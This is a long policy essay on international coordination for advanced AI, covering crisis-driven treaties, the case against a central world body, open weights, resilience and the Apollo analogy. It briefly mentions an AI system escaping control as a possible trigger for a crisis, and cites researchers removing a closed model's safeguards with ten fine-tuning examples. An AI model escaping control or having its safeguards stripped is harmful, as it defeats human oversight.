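The first obstacle is geopolitical. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to accept foreign limits. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Both governments have at times refused to sign even non-binding declarations on AI. Less powerful countries mostly want access to the technology and are wary of strict rules that might block it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how everyone in such negotiations professes support for responsible AI while postponing or diluting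 actual constraints. The G7's risk reports on advanced models, for example, are voluntary, so no country has to hold back its own industry.

The other barriers are weak international bodies, regulators outmatched by the companies, and a loss of shared facts. The United Nations works by consensus, so its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept. In 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Governments that distrust each other's evidence can't agree on how large the risk is.

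Only the first of these barriers is plainly a clash between states' interests. People who want an inspectorate would say the second and third are the problems they already complain about, and people who put culture first would say the same of the fourth. Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right that the clash matters most, but they don't show that resolving it would remove the other barriers.

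Those who see rival interests as the obstacle expect governments to act when doing nothing would hurt them more than coordinating, and think only a crisis is likely to make inaction that harmful. The crisis might be a financial collapse caused by AI, an autonomous weapon used in a way widely seen as unacceptable, or a system that escapes control. Such shocks leave governments less time to decide and weaken the people who normally block action.

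In the worked example, a crisis raises D, the shared loss if either side races. To stop A from racing alone, D has to be above 1 when k is 0, but above 7 when k is 0.5, because A then counts half of B's loss as a gain. This fits the report's view that only a severe shock would be enough. The two sides would still need a quick way to stop together, since shared danger alone never stops A from racing if B races.

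### What earlier crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues briefly mention that binding nuclear safety conventions followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and that the September 2001 attacks changed financial monitoring and security cooperation. They examine three other crises in detail, including the WannaCry attack, in which the attackers used ransomware to lock the files on infected computers and demanded payment.

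| Crisis | Damage | What followed | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset values | Basel III rules on bank capital, the Financial Stability Board, a larger role for the G20 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, at a cost of about $8 billion | A centralised cyber response in Britain, but very little international governance | A new British cyber security centre, and no international body with jurisdiction |
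| COVID-19, from 2019 | Over 7 million recorded deaths, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all | Separate national responses, and later a Pandemic Agreement with important parts missing or non-binding | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers |

The response to the 2008 financial crisis went best. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers to act. Under one of the reforms that followed, regulators score the world's largest banks, and those above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. A compute threshold might work in much the same way for AI developers. Poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little say in the new rules.

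The WannaCry attack could have been avoided, since Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. A lone researcher stopped its spread by buying a domain name. Wilkinson and colleagues say WannaCry clarified that states shouldn't attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But a group of government experts had developed United Nations norms on this by 2015, so the attack reinforced a norm states already had.

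COVID-19 did far more harm than either but produced less cooperation. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and distrusted the experts. The size of a disaster evidently doesn't decide what governments do afterwards.

From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues pick out four conditions:

- officials describe the event as a shared threat
- somebody with accepted authority can take decisions quickly
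- there are existing bodies or procedures to act through
- the main players' incentives line up well enough to keep the reforms going

Three cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, and the last condition is little more than the claim that states cooperate when their interests allow it. The financial precedent is also an easier case. China follows Basel III, so rivals can adopt the same rules after a shock, but a country that makes its banks hold more capital doesn't give its rivals a military advantage.

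### What this means for drafting treaties now

Governments tend to use existing mechanisms in a crisis because attention moves on before anyone can build new ones. START took nine years to negotiate, and no government would stay frightened that long. An existing body already has a legal mandate, staff, and members who know its procedures. Even the Financial Stability Board succeeded an older forum. An existing body or text is also an obvious choice for rivals to agree on, so each can guess what the other will accept.

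A treaty is therefore worth drafting before states are willing to sign it. Chatham House calls this an off-the-shelf agreement. The precedent is an American-led draft on refrigerant gases that was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House recommends that states settle the main duties and definitions in advance, divide the text into modules for different kinds of crisis, and use established means of enforcement where they can. It also recommends that they agree on red lines, such as AI help with designing biological weapons, that would trigger specific procedures.

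MIRI's draft only partly meets this test. The text exists, but it comes from a non-profit rather than from governments that have discussed it, and its technical body would have to start from nothing. The agency Belfield proposes would grow out of the existing safety institutes, so it fits the precedents better, though it would do much less.

Chatham House suggests leaving the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until states bring the agreement into force. But those are the questions on which states' interests conflict, so a draft that leaves them open would postpone the hardest bargaining until the height of the crisis.

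The other preparations are less ambitious and probably easier to get:

- Safety institutes would have a formal role in emergencies, and governments would have extra powers that start at agreed triggers and stay subject to the courts.
- Developers would build in circuit breakers, which block dangerous outputs, and switches that shut a system down.
- Leaders would have hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington, and companies would have trusted channels for reporting failures.
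- Officials would rehearse crises, and countries would investigate their causes jointly.

Chatham House proposes starting with rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries, because those countries already trust each other. That is practical, but China is less likely to accept an investigation in which only America's allies took part.

### How a crisis could go wrong

A crisis could also make the race worse. If an AI-run attack shut down American power stations and officials blamed Beijing, they might conclude that the United States needed stronger AI sooner. In the worked example, k would rise along with D. The report's conditions allow for this by requiring harm that falls equally on all the major powers, but nobody can ensure that a disaster would meet that requirement.

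Rules written in a hurry tend to focus on the kind of disaster that prompted them. After a market crash caused by automated trading, governments might regulate trading systems thoroughly but leave the training of frontier models unregulated.

Wilkinson and colleagues say plainly that they don't want a crisis, and preparing for one is sensible. But for people who fear extinction, the worst problem with counting on a crisis is that the right kind may not come in time. It would have to be bad enough to frighten two governments but mild enough to leave them able to respond. An early system that escaped control and was caught would be enough, but if the first warning were an escaped superintelligence, there might be no chance to respond.

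Interests are also less fixed than the realist argument assumes. Jervis stressed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. He reprinted a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officials who wrote it compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. They thought they were calculating Britain's interest, but they left out the option that neither country would build, which might have suited both.

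Two recent papers give reasons why rival states might cooperate on AI without a crisis first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state falling behind in a race to superintelligence might attack its rival before the rival could finish, so restraint serves every state involved. *Against racing to AGI* argues that once the leading countries understand the dangers, they face a stag hunt, so cooperation becomes realistic. It adds that deterrence could buy time for cooperation to work. If these arguments are sound, a good briefing might achieve some of what a disaster would. But understanding the danger isn't always enough. The Americans who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950 knew what it could do, and the side that feared a Soviet lead won.

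The interests view would be wrong about the obstacle if the United States and China accepted inspected limits on frontier training before any disaster, and the limits made both of them give something up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites their November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons as an example of rivals reducing a shared risk. That agreement is weak evidence against the interests view because neither side probably had to give up much.

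The prediction about crises would also fail if a disaster hurt both countries badly, everyone understood the cause, and a draft treaty was ready, but no binding agreement followed within two years. Supporters would need to say beforehand how large a disaster counts, or they could always reply that the last one was too small. WannaCry cost about $8 billion and hardly changed international rules. A binding treaty prompted by events as limited as the AI security incidents of 2026 would therefore suggest that states need a much smaller shock than these precedents imply.

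## The case against one central world body

Most supporters of a treaty, a joint laboratory or a bargain after a crisis think a strong central institution would be worth having, though they disagree about how to get one. Other writers accept that advanced AI needs coordination but argue that a single powerful body is the wrong way to provide it.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of it, while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of separate agreements. They don't oppose a central body outright, since it would have more political power and small states could afford to attend its meetings. But much of the case against one comes from the historical examples they describe.

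### Concentrated power

An agency that can stop anyone from training a powerful model can also choose who may train one. The powers over chips and researchers in MIRI's draft treaty would help an honest inspector, but they would be equally useful to a government that wanted to cripple a competitor or silence a critic. Forethought proposed kill switches and divided control to guard against such abuse in a joint project, but if a world body ignored its own safeguards, there might be nobody outside it strong enough to enforce them.

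Capture is a separate danger. Cihon and colleagues mention accusations that companies had undue influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single target. They add that rich states and companies can send people to every meeting of a scattered system while poorer ones can't, so dividing up the work doesn't reliably prevent capture. But it limits the damage, because whoever captures one body gains only that body's powers.

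### Early mistakes that last

MIRI's proposed upper limit on training runs is one hundredth of the level at which Belfield would start requiring licences. The gap partly reflects their different aims, but it also shows how little anyone knows about where to set a limit. A world body founded now would have to write a similar guess into its rules.

Institutions can be slow to correct their mistakes. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to refrigerant gases that turned out to heat the climate strongly. States didn't agree to phase those gases down until 2016. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a drawback of having no central environmental authority, but it also shows how long a mistake can last under one treaty. Cihon and colleagues also point out that an ineffective body may survive and block better ones, and that a public failure could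 discredit later proposals, so a badly designed central body could be a "fate worse than fragmentation".

They suggest regular renegotiation, rules that expire, and separate modules that members can replace. These measures are sensible for a licensing agency but suit a prohibition less well, because a halt that has to last for decades becomes fragile if members must renew it every five years.

### The pace of consensus

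In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a compute threshold proposed at the start of a 91-month negotiation would be about 4,000 times too high by the end.

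Wide membership also tends to weaken the rules. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators made most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement legally non-binding so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to the UN's new AI panel and dialogue. It argues that consensus bodies can't keep up with fast-changing technology or respond well to an unforeseen crisis, and that the UN can't enforce its resolutions or count on its funding.

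This is a strong objection to a body with 193 equal members. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which includes emergency powers, though these powers are fast because they concentrate power.

### Poorer countries and open weights

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and adapt. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that such models are among the few routes to advanced AI for countries that can't train their own. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the processors AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A ministry without those processors can still download a small model, adapt it to a local language and run it on ordinary servers. If a world body banned open weights, the ministry would have to send its data to a foreign company or do without AI.

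Gomes also thinks that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored machines. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months.

Supporters of restricting open models usually argue that users can strip out the safety training. Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness, citing researchers who used OpenAI's own service to remove the safeguards from one with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. This reply is only partly convincing, because a company can monitor that service or switch it off but can't recall a downloaded model. Gomes favours a body like the IAEA, with checks built into chips, so he objects to restricting access rather than to central institutions as such.

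Restricting who can build the best models could also hold back safety research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build these models, only those companies' employees get the deep access that safety research needs.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the best reason for wanting the capacity these critics fear. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He sees two gaps that leave the world exposed to such a technology. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something catastrophic, and nothing can make states cooperate when doing so goes against their vital interests.

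Each gap needs a different remedy. If anybody could destroy a city with common materials, states would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the feed and officers stepping in when something looked suspicious. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But if a technology rewarded whichever state struck first, even perfect surveillance at home would not help, and the world would need governance strong enough to restrain states.

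Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and policing. He deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides, so he isn't recommending such a system. The downsides are severe, because the cameras used to catch bomb-makers can also be used to catch dissidents. A world authority that can overrule any state determined to race ahead on AI can also overrule a state that resists tyranny, and the authority's opponents would have nowhere to flee.

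If a central world authority would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, and lasting oppression would be half as bad as catastrophe, the authority is worth creating only if it has less than a 16 per cent chance of becoming oppressive. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. But anyone who supports or opposes a powerful world body is making a rough version of this comparison.

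Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, which bears on the culture-first view. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only about 5 or 10 per cent, since very few such people might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks a more peaceful attitude could help a great deal where a few powerful states control the technology, even if only some of them adopt it. Cultural change is therefore more promising against a race between the United States and China than against a lone terrorist with an open-weight model.

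### Overlapping bodies with separate tasks

The alternative closest to present practice is to have many institutions, each handling AI in its own field. The aviation agency would deal with AI in aircraft and the labour organisation with AI at work, while several separate treaties could cover military uses. Cihon and colleagues note that a powerful state might sign one or two of these treaties even if it refused a complete package.

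Campaigners can also leave a forum that is stuck. When talks on landmines stalled in a body that worked by consensus, supporters of a ban took the issue elsewhere and got the Ottawa Treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But powerful countries can do the same, as when rich countries moved talks on intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones.

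Separate bodies sometimes come together, as many trade agreements did in the WTO, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the bodies contradict each other, whether they cooperate, and whether anybody fills the gaps. In 2020 they listed AI that outperforms people at every task among the problems that no international law clearly covered. Separate bodies are good at regulating familiar uses, but no existing agency is clearly responsible for the training of general-purpose frontier models.

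### National laws that recognise each other

Under mutual recognition, each country licenses its own developers and accepts licences from countries with equivalent rules. If a British regulator approved a model, the company could then sell it in Japan without a second review. Countries would not need a world agency, and a country that let its standards slip would lose its partners' recognition.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a related plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out. Belfield's chip agreement works similarly, but an international agency certifies its members.

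Mutual recognition depends on its weakest regulator. Suppose ten countries take part and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that can apply to all of them has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approval, compared with 10 per cent under a single world regulator of the same quality. Members could let any regulator suspend another's approval, but then any of the ten could also block a harmless model.

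A club also has to win over outsiders. Hatz warns that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality, and reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a chip club the same way.

### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

Belfield's and MIRI's plans both depend on non-proliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most effort into resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They think enforcing limits will require ever harsher measures as training gets cheaper. They also think limits make society brittle, because one leak or one failed safety technique can defeat the limits. If most products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in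 Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the means to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- preparing specific defences, with early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers
- spreading power, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

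Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that openly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so restriction gains only that much time. Their main precedent is computer security. Software companies responded to worms by paying people to report flaws and by testing code automatically, often with tools that attackers could also use. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. To guard against biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

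Governments have done little of this. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This is a problem for their own proposal, which needs the competence they say the American government lacks.

They also concede that the fourth group of measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that defending against one would require central control. They still recommend those measures, cautiously and with a readiness to change course, though changing course would come too late for any weights already published. Their position depends on treating catastrophic loss of control as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect the first three groups to help in any future, so someone who rates that risk higher can still adopt those.

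### Shares in place of an agency

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) outlines a model in which company shares would serve some of the functions of a new institution. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors from any country could buy shares in them, and the host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate them. He describes this as an extension of the present situation, in which many AI companies and their suppliers are already publicly traded.

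In his single-company version, everyone could buy shares with one vote each. The company might reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes for founders or for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. A single country might own up to 20 per cent. Because some shares would carry more votes than others, an owner's share of the profits could differ from their share of control. If 90 per cent of the shares carried one vote each, 9.9 per cent carried ten and 0.1 per cent carried a thousand, the owners of that 0.1 per cent would cast 35 per cent of the votes.

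Foreigners will invest only if they trust the host not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests legal pledges against nationalisation, data centres in several countries, and cryptographic keys that let foreign governments shut those centres down together. With nine key-holders, for example, the machines might need signed messages from at least four holders to keep running, so any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages. He also expects rich and influential shareholders to defend their property.

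Owning shares in each other could also make rivals less inclined to race. In the worked example, without any penalty or norm, suppose A and B each own a share s of the other. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − 6s by racing, so A does better by holding back once s passes one sixth. If B races, A gets 6s − 2 by holding back and 0 by racing, so once s passes one third, A does better by holding back whatever B does. With a stake of 20 per cent, each side's best choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. However, this assumes that the payoffs are money. A dividend wouldn't compensate Beijing for American military superiority, and Bostrom accepts that present levels of foreign ownership are certainly not enough to make rivals give up their own projects.

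Bostrom claims the model would also be fairer than an American state project. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and poor countries would have very little say under either. The host government would still set the safety rules. Bostrom says he isn't strongly convinced of the proposal and mainly wants people to compare it with the others.

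### Where developers could go

Supporters of a central body reply that every decentralised arrangement leaves gaps. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another, and governments may compete to attract it. Moving is hard for frontier developers for now, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI computing power. But if the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third of its level each year, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about a month, and many countries could host one.

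A central body closes those gaps only if nearly every country with enough chips joins, and recruiting them all brings back slow negotiations and weak rules. The choice therefore depends on which risk matters most:

| Arrangement | Handles better | Handles worse |
|---|---|---|
| Central body with inspectors | A race between states, or one dangerous training run | Abuse of power and lasting mistakes |
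| Overlapping bodies | Known uses, such as aircraft or weapons | Frontier training |
| Mutual recognition | Product safety among friendly countries | Developers that seek out the weakest regulator |
| Resilience | Cyberattacks, terrorism and leaked models | Disasters that leave nobody to recover |
| Open global investment | Seizure by one government, or exclusion from the profits | Military rivalry |

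Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body might cover only large-scale computing or the most dangerous systems. Such an agency would have less power to abuse and fewer rules to get wrong, and other bodies could handle the rest. But the United States and China would still have to accept limits on the part of AI they most want to lead.

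## What the Apollo programme shows about large coordinated efforts

Every proposal so far asks governments to attempt something large and unfamiliar, and supporters can answer doubters by citing the Apollo programme. NASA, the American space agency, ran the programme between 1961 and 1972, landing twelve people on the Moon and bringing them home. The Apollo analogy is the claim that AI needs an effort organised in the same way, but the people who make this claim want quite different things.

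Some people invoke Apollo to call for a national programme to build advanced AI, and others to call for a large public effort to make AI safe. The analogy could also describe a collective effort to put in place the inspectors, agreements and trusted communication channels that rivals would need before they could slow down together. Only that kind of effort would directly address the race dynamic.

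Demis Hassabis has also used the comparison, but more loosely. IBTimes UK reported that he told a Google event in 2015 that the idea behind DeepMind was "to create a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, quotes him that November calling the company a "moon-shot project that focuses on ambitious, long-term goals". He meant a company laboratory, which then had almost 150 research scientists. He set no deadline, and in the same lecture he said human-level AI was many decades away.

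### A national programme to build AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that Apollo was the better model. Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They want the United States to lead in AI and think a secret military project would make that less likely.

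They argue that secrecy would cost the programme public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but people still associate it with the bomb. They argue that a secret project would also concentrate power in a few hands and draw the country into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China builds very well. They also reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would bring victory just by existing. They expect it to be useful in countless fields, so the country that applies it most widely would gain most.

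Their Apollo-style programme has seven aims:

1. Spread AI through the economy, with public education and local advisers for small businesses.
2. Pursue civilian uses with measurable results, such as personalised schooling and better health care.
3. Fund technical approaches that companies neglect, partly in case China finds a better one.
4. Pay for safety research, and for security that protects models from theft.
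5. Collect national data, including records of how experts solve hard problems.
6. Expand energy production, especially nuclear power.
7. Use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

This is a reasonable industrial policy but a weak plan for coordination. In the worked example, A would have more funding but would still be racing. Diplomacy comes last and consists mostly of presenting the programme as peaceful science. NASA presented Apollo that way too, while racing the Soviet Union.

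Apollo may also have been more like the Manhattan Project than Chessen and Martell suggest. An essay in The New Atlantis, critical of Apollo's influence on later space policy, describes NASA's command structure as centralised along Manhattan Project lines because Kennedy's deadline left no time for anything else. Apollo was public and civilian, but NASA ran it from the top towards one goal, whereas Chessen and Martell have seven goals and no deadlines.

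An earlier version appeared in *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023), written just after the boardroom crisis at OpenAI. Leader concluded from the crisis that private companies shouldn't control AGI, and that an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would not be enough. He wanted democratic governments to build AGI themselves, borrowing concentrated effort from the Manhattan Project, public engagement from Apollo, and open, decentralised research from ARPANET, the American network that became the internet.

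This would mean a national AGI agency, a law setting safety and ethical standards, and an international coalition, perhaps with a special tax on technology companies to pay for the work. Leader says little about how a project could be as focused as the first model and as open as the third. His coalition would set standards, share research and mediate disputes, so he goes further towards coordination than Chessen and Martell. But he limits the coalition to democratic nations, which leaves out China.

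### A public effort on AI safety

A 2023 essay in Salon proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would have the urgency of the Manhattan Project but aim to make AI safe before anyone built AGI. It listed Apollo and the International Space Station among the large projects that could inspire the work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) sets out a more detailed plan. The US government would compel the leading companies to join a venture under a civilian agency and would sort their work into three levels of risk. They could develop ordinary products freely. For models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept audits and keep the weights closed. The riskiest training could take place only in government data centres cut off from the internet.

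The project would also train models larger than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers could see dangerous behaviour years before such systems reached the market. The Foundation thought several billion dollars would be enough, since GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train. That is no longer enough, because companies now spend so much that a government would need a far larger budget to stay years ahead of them. Trying to stay ahead would also speed up the technology the project was meant to study.

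Compelling companies to cooperate could still slow a race among American developers, because a national government has authority over them and can impose the penalty F. No institution has comparable authority over the American and Chinese governments.

Public spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs an international fund for alignment, the study of how to make AI follow human intent. UK AISI says the fund has supported 60 projects and that total support for the research has reached £27 million, or about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. Chessen and Martell estimate that one year of an Apollo-sized effort would cost $100 billion today, nearly 3,000 times as much. UK AISI says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

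### An effort to build the capacity to coordinate

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), Weyl, Evans and White come close to proposing this, though they don't mention Apollo. They write that large sums go into making AI more capable while hardly any money goes into preparing society for it, and they call for large, coordinated investments in institutions, norms and skills. Their precedents include the Bretton Woods conference, where 44 nations designed a new system for the world economy, and ARPANET, whose users worked out its standards together.

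Weyl and colleagues say history suggests that the binding constraint is usually a lack of institutional arrangements that let different groups contribute what only they can, and of patient funding to sustain them, rather than a lack of good ideas. That puts them closer to the people who want institutions first, although they would invest in norms at the same time. But most of their programme concerns identity systems, courts, schools and workplaces, and a country could do all of it well while still racing to build advanced AI.

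The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2019) makes a similar appeal on climate change, asking governments to recover the "public spirit of the Apollo program" to deal with it. She credits the Moon landing to imagination, common purpose and a willingness to spend. Polls can partly show whether Apollo really rested on common purpose.

### What Apollo had

Apollo grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union, which put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit on 12 April 1961. The New Atlantis describes how Kennedy and his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, then asked the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun which space project would give them the best chance of beating the Soviets. He saw only a "sporting chance" of being first to send a rocket to or around the Moon, but an excellent chance of being first to land a crew there. On 25 May Kennedy announced the goal of a crewed landing, which he had chosen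 in large part because America could get there first.

Apollo also had a clear goal with a deadline. NASA had to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade, and anyone with a television could tell whether it had. Haigh (2019), in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, points out that NASA had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience when Kennedy set the deadline. Managers worked backwards from the deadline to decide when each of thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing, and then when engineers had to design and order it. Flights before the landing tested the parts in turn.

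About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its height, most of them for contractors, but a single agency, NASA, decided what they built and when.

Money was hardly a limit either. Haigh puts Apollo's total cost at $25 billion. NASA's whole budget reached $5.1 billion in 1964 and $5.3 billion in 1965, according to Scientific American. The New Atlantis reports that Apollo took 4 per cent of federal spending at its peak.

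Finally, the physics was known. Haigh argues that nobody can schedule a project that depends on scientific breakthroughs, because nobody can predict when those will come. Apollo's managers spent money to push existing technology further, and when two methods would both work, they chose the better-proven, more expensive one.

Very little of this carries over:

| | Apollo | Building advanced AI | Making AI safe | Coordinating between rivals |
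|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A landing and safe return by the end of 1969 | No agreed test for AGI | No agreed proof that a system is safe | A signature is visible, but lasting compliance takes years to establish |
| Who decides | NASA | Several competing companies | Companies, universities and small public funds | Governments that answer to nobody above them |
| The rival | Supplies the motive | Supplies the motive | A reason to cut corners | Has to take part |
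| Known methods | Yes | Partly | Mostly not | For counting chips, yes; for creating trust, no |

The rival's role is the difference between Apollo and AI that matters most for coordination. Kennedy could order a Moon landing without the Soviet Union's permission, but a president who wants both the United States and China to slow AI development needs China to agree. China can also change its plans in response to American ones.

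### How much money this was

Chessen and Martell estimate that Apollo took about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly seven times that in 2026, about $725 billion according to a Tom's Hardware (2026) report published after their first-quarter results.

Haigh scaled the programme's entire cost to the American economy of 2019 and got about $600 billion. The economy has since grown by around half in dollar terms, so the figure would now be nearer $900 billion. The four companies would spend that much in about 15 months. (The comparison is rough, because their investment covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and they make some of it abroad.)

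An American programme to build AI therefore wouldn't add much by its size alone, and Chessen and Martell are wise to direct theirs towards what companies neglect. But one year of spending at Apollo's level would transform either AI safety or coordination, if somebody could find useful ways to spend the money. Inspectors, test laboratories and monitoring hardware would all cost far less than that, so a lack of money is probably not what prevents governments from having them.

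### How far Apollo relied on the public

Americans were more divided over the Moon landing in the 1960s than many people remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls showing that, throughout the decade, 45 to 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority said Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969, the month of the landing, and then it was only 53 per cent. More than half said the government should pay to send people to the Moon only once, in October 1965.

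Other polls from the period agree:

| Poll | Question | In favour (per cent) | Against (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 1961 | Spend about $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33 | 58 |
| Harris, 1967 | Support the goal of landing a man on the Moon? | 43 | 46 |
| Harris, April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39 | 56 |

The Gallup result is from Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, the 1967 figures are from HuffPost, and the 1970 poll is from another article in The New Atlantis. The wording of the questions may have lowered support, because both questions that named a price implied a total well above the $25 billion that Apollo cost. The National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) reports that Gallup told people the trip would cost an average of $225 each.

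HuffPost reports that majorities have thought the Moon landing worth the effort only since the 1980s, so nostalgia probably explains much of the common purpose that people now see in Apollo.

Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for "hard-edged political reasons", using spaceflight as a substitute for military confrontation. But he thinks such a programme needs political leaders who agree and a public that at least tolerates it. The abstract of his later paper, reproduced in Cowing's *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (2018), suggests that public support mattered less than most people had claimed and that a small base of supporters carried NASA's work forward.

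This is bad for the version of the culture-first view that starts with the public. A government can build a huge institution quickly while most voters would rather spend the money on something else. (In one 1965 poll that HuffPost cites, 57 per cent preferred removing the salt from seawater.)

Defenders of the view can reply that Apollo rested on a deeper culture. An editorial in Aerospace America credits the landing to societies that had come to value science, technology and facts, and to an American determination to spread freedom. This explanation is too broad to test, since the Soviet Union also valued science and lost the race. But it is partly right, because American leaders already believed they had to beat Moscow and Kennedy did not need to persuade them. Apollo went along with the culture of government elites, so it offers no evidence about how quickly a programme for restraint,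 which would have to go against that culture, could succeed.

### Kennedy's offer to Moscow

Kennedy also tried to turn the race into a joint effort. In June 1961, days after announcing the American goal, he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna and suggested that they cooperate on the Moon, but Khrushchev declined. Kennedy tried again in public on 20 September 1963, when he proposed a joint expedition to the United Nations General Assembly and asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a national competition.

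The Soviet government never formally accepted Kennedy's 1963 proposal for a joint moon landing. Congress disliked the idea and barred NASA from spending that year's appropriation on a joint landing with any other country without its consent. Kennedy died before the restriction became law, and Johnson continued the national programme.

Kennedy got a national mobilisation for a Moon landing within weeks, but in two and a half years he couldn't get international cooperation on the same goal with the same agency. The difference was who had to agree. Mobilisation needed Congress, which was afraid of falling behind. A joint landing needed both Congress and Moscow, and each had reasons to distrust the deal. The Soviets would have had to show Americans rockets closely related to their missiles, and some in Congress saw no point in cooperating with a rival they were paying to beat.

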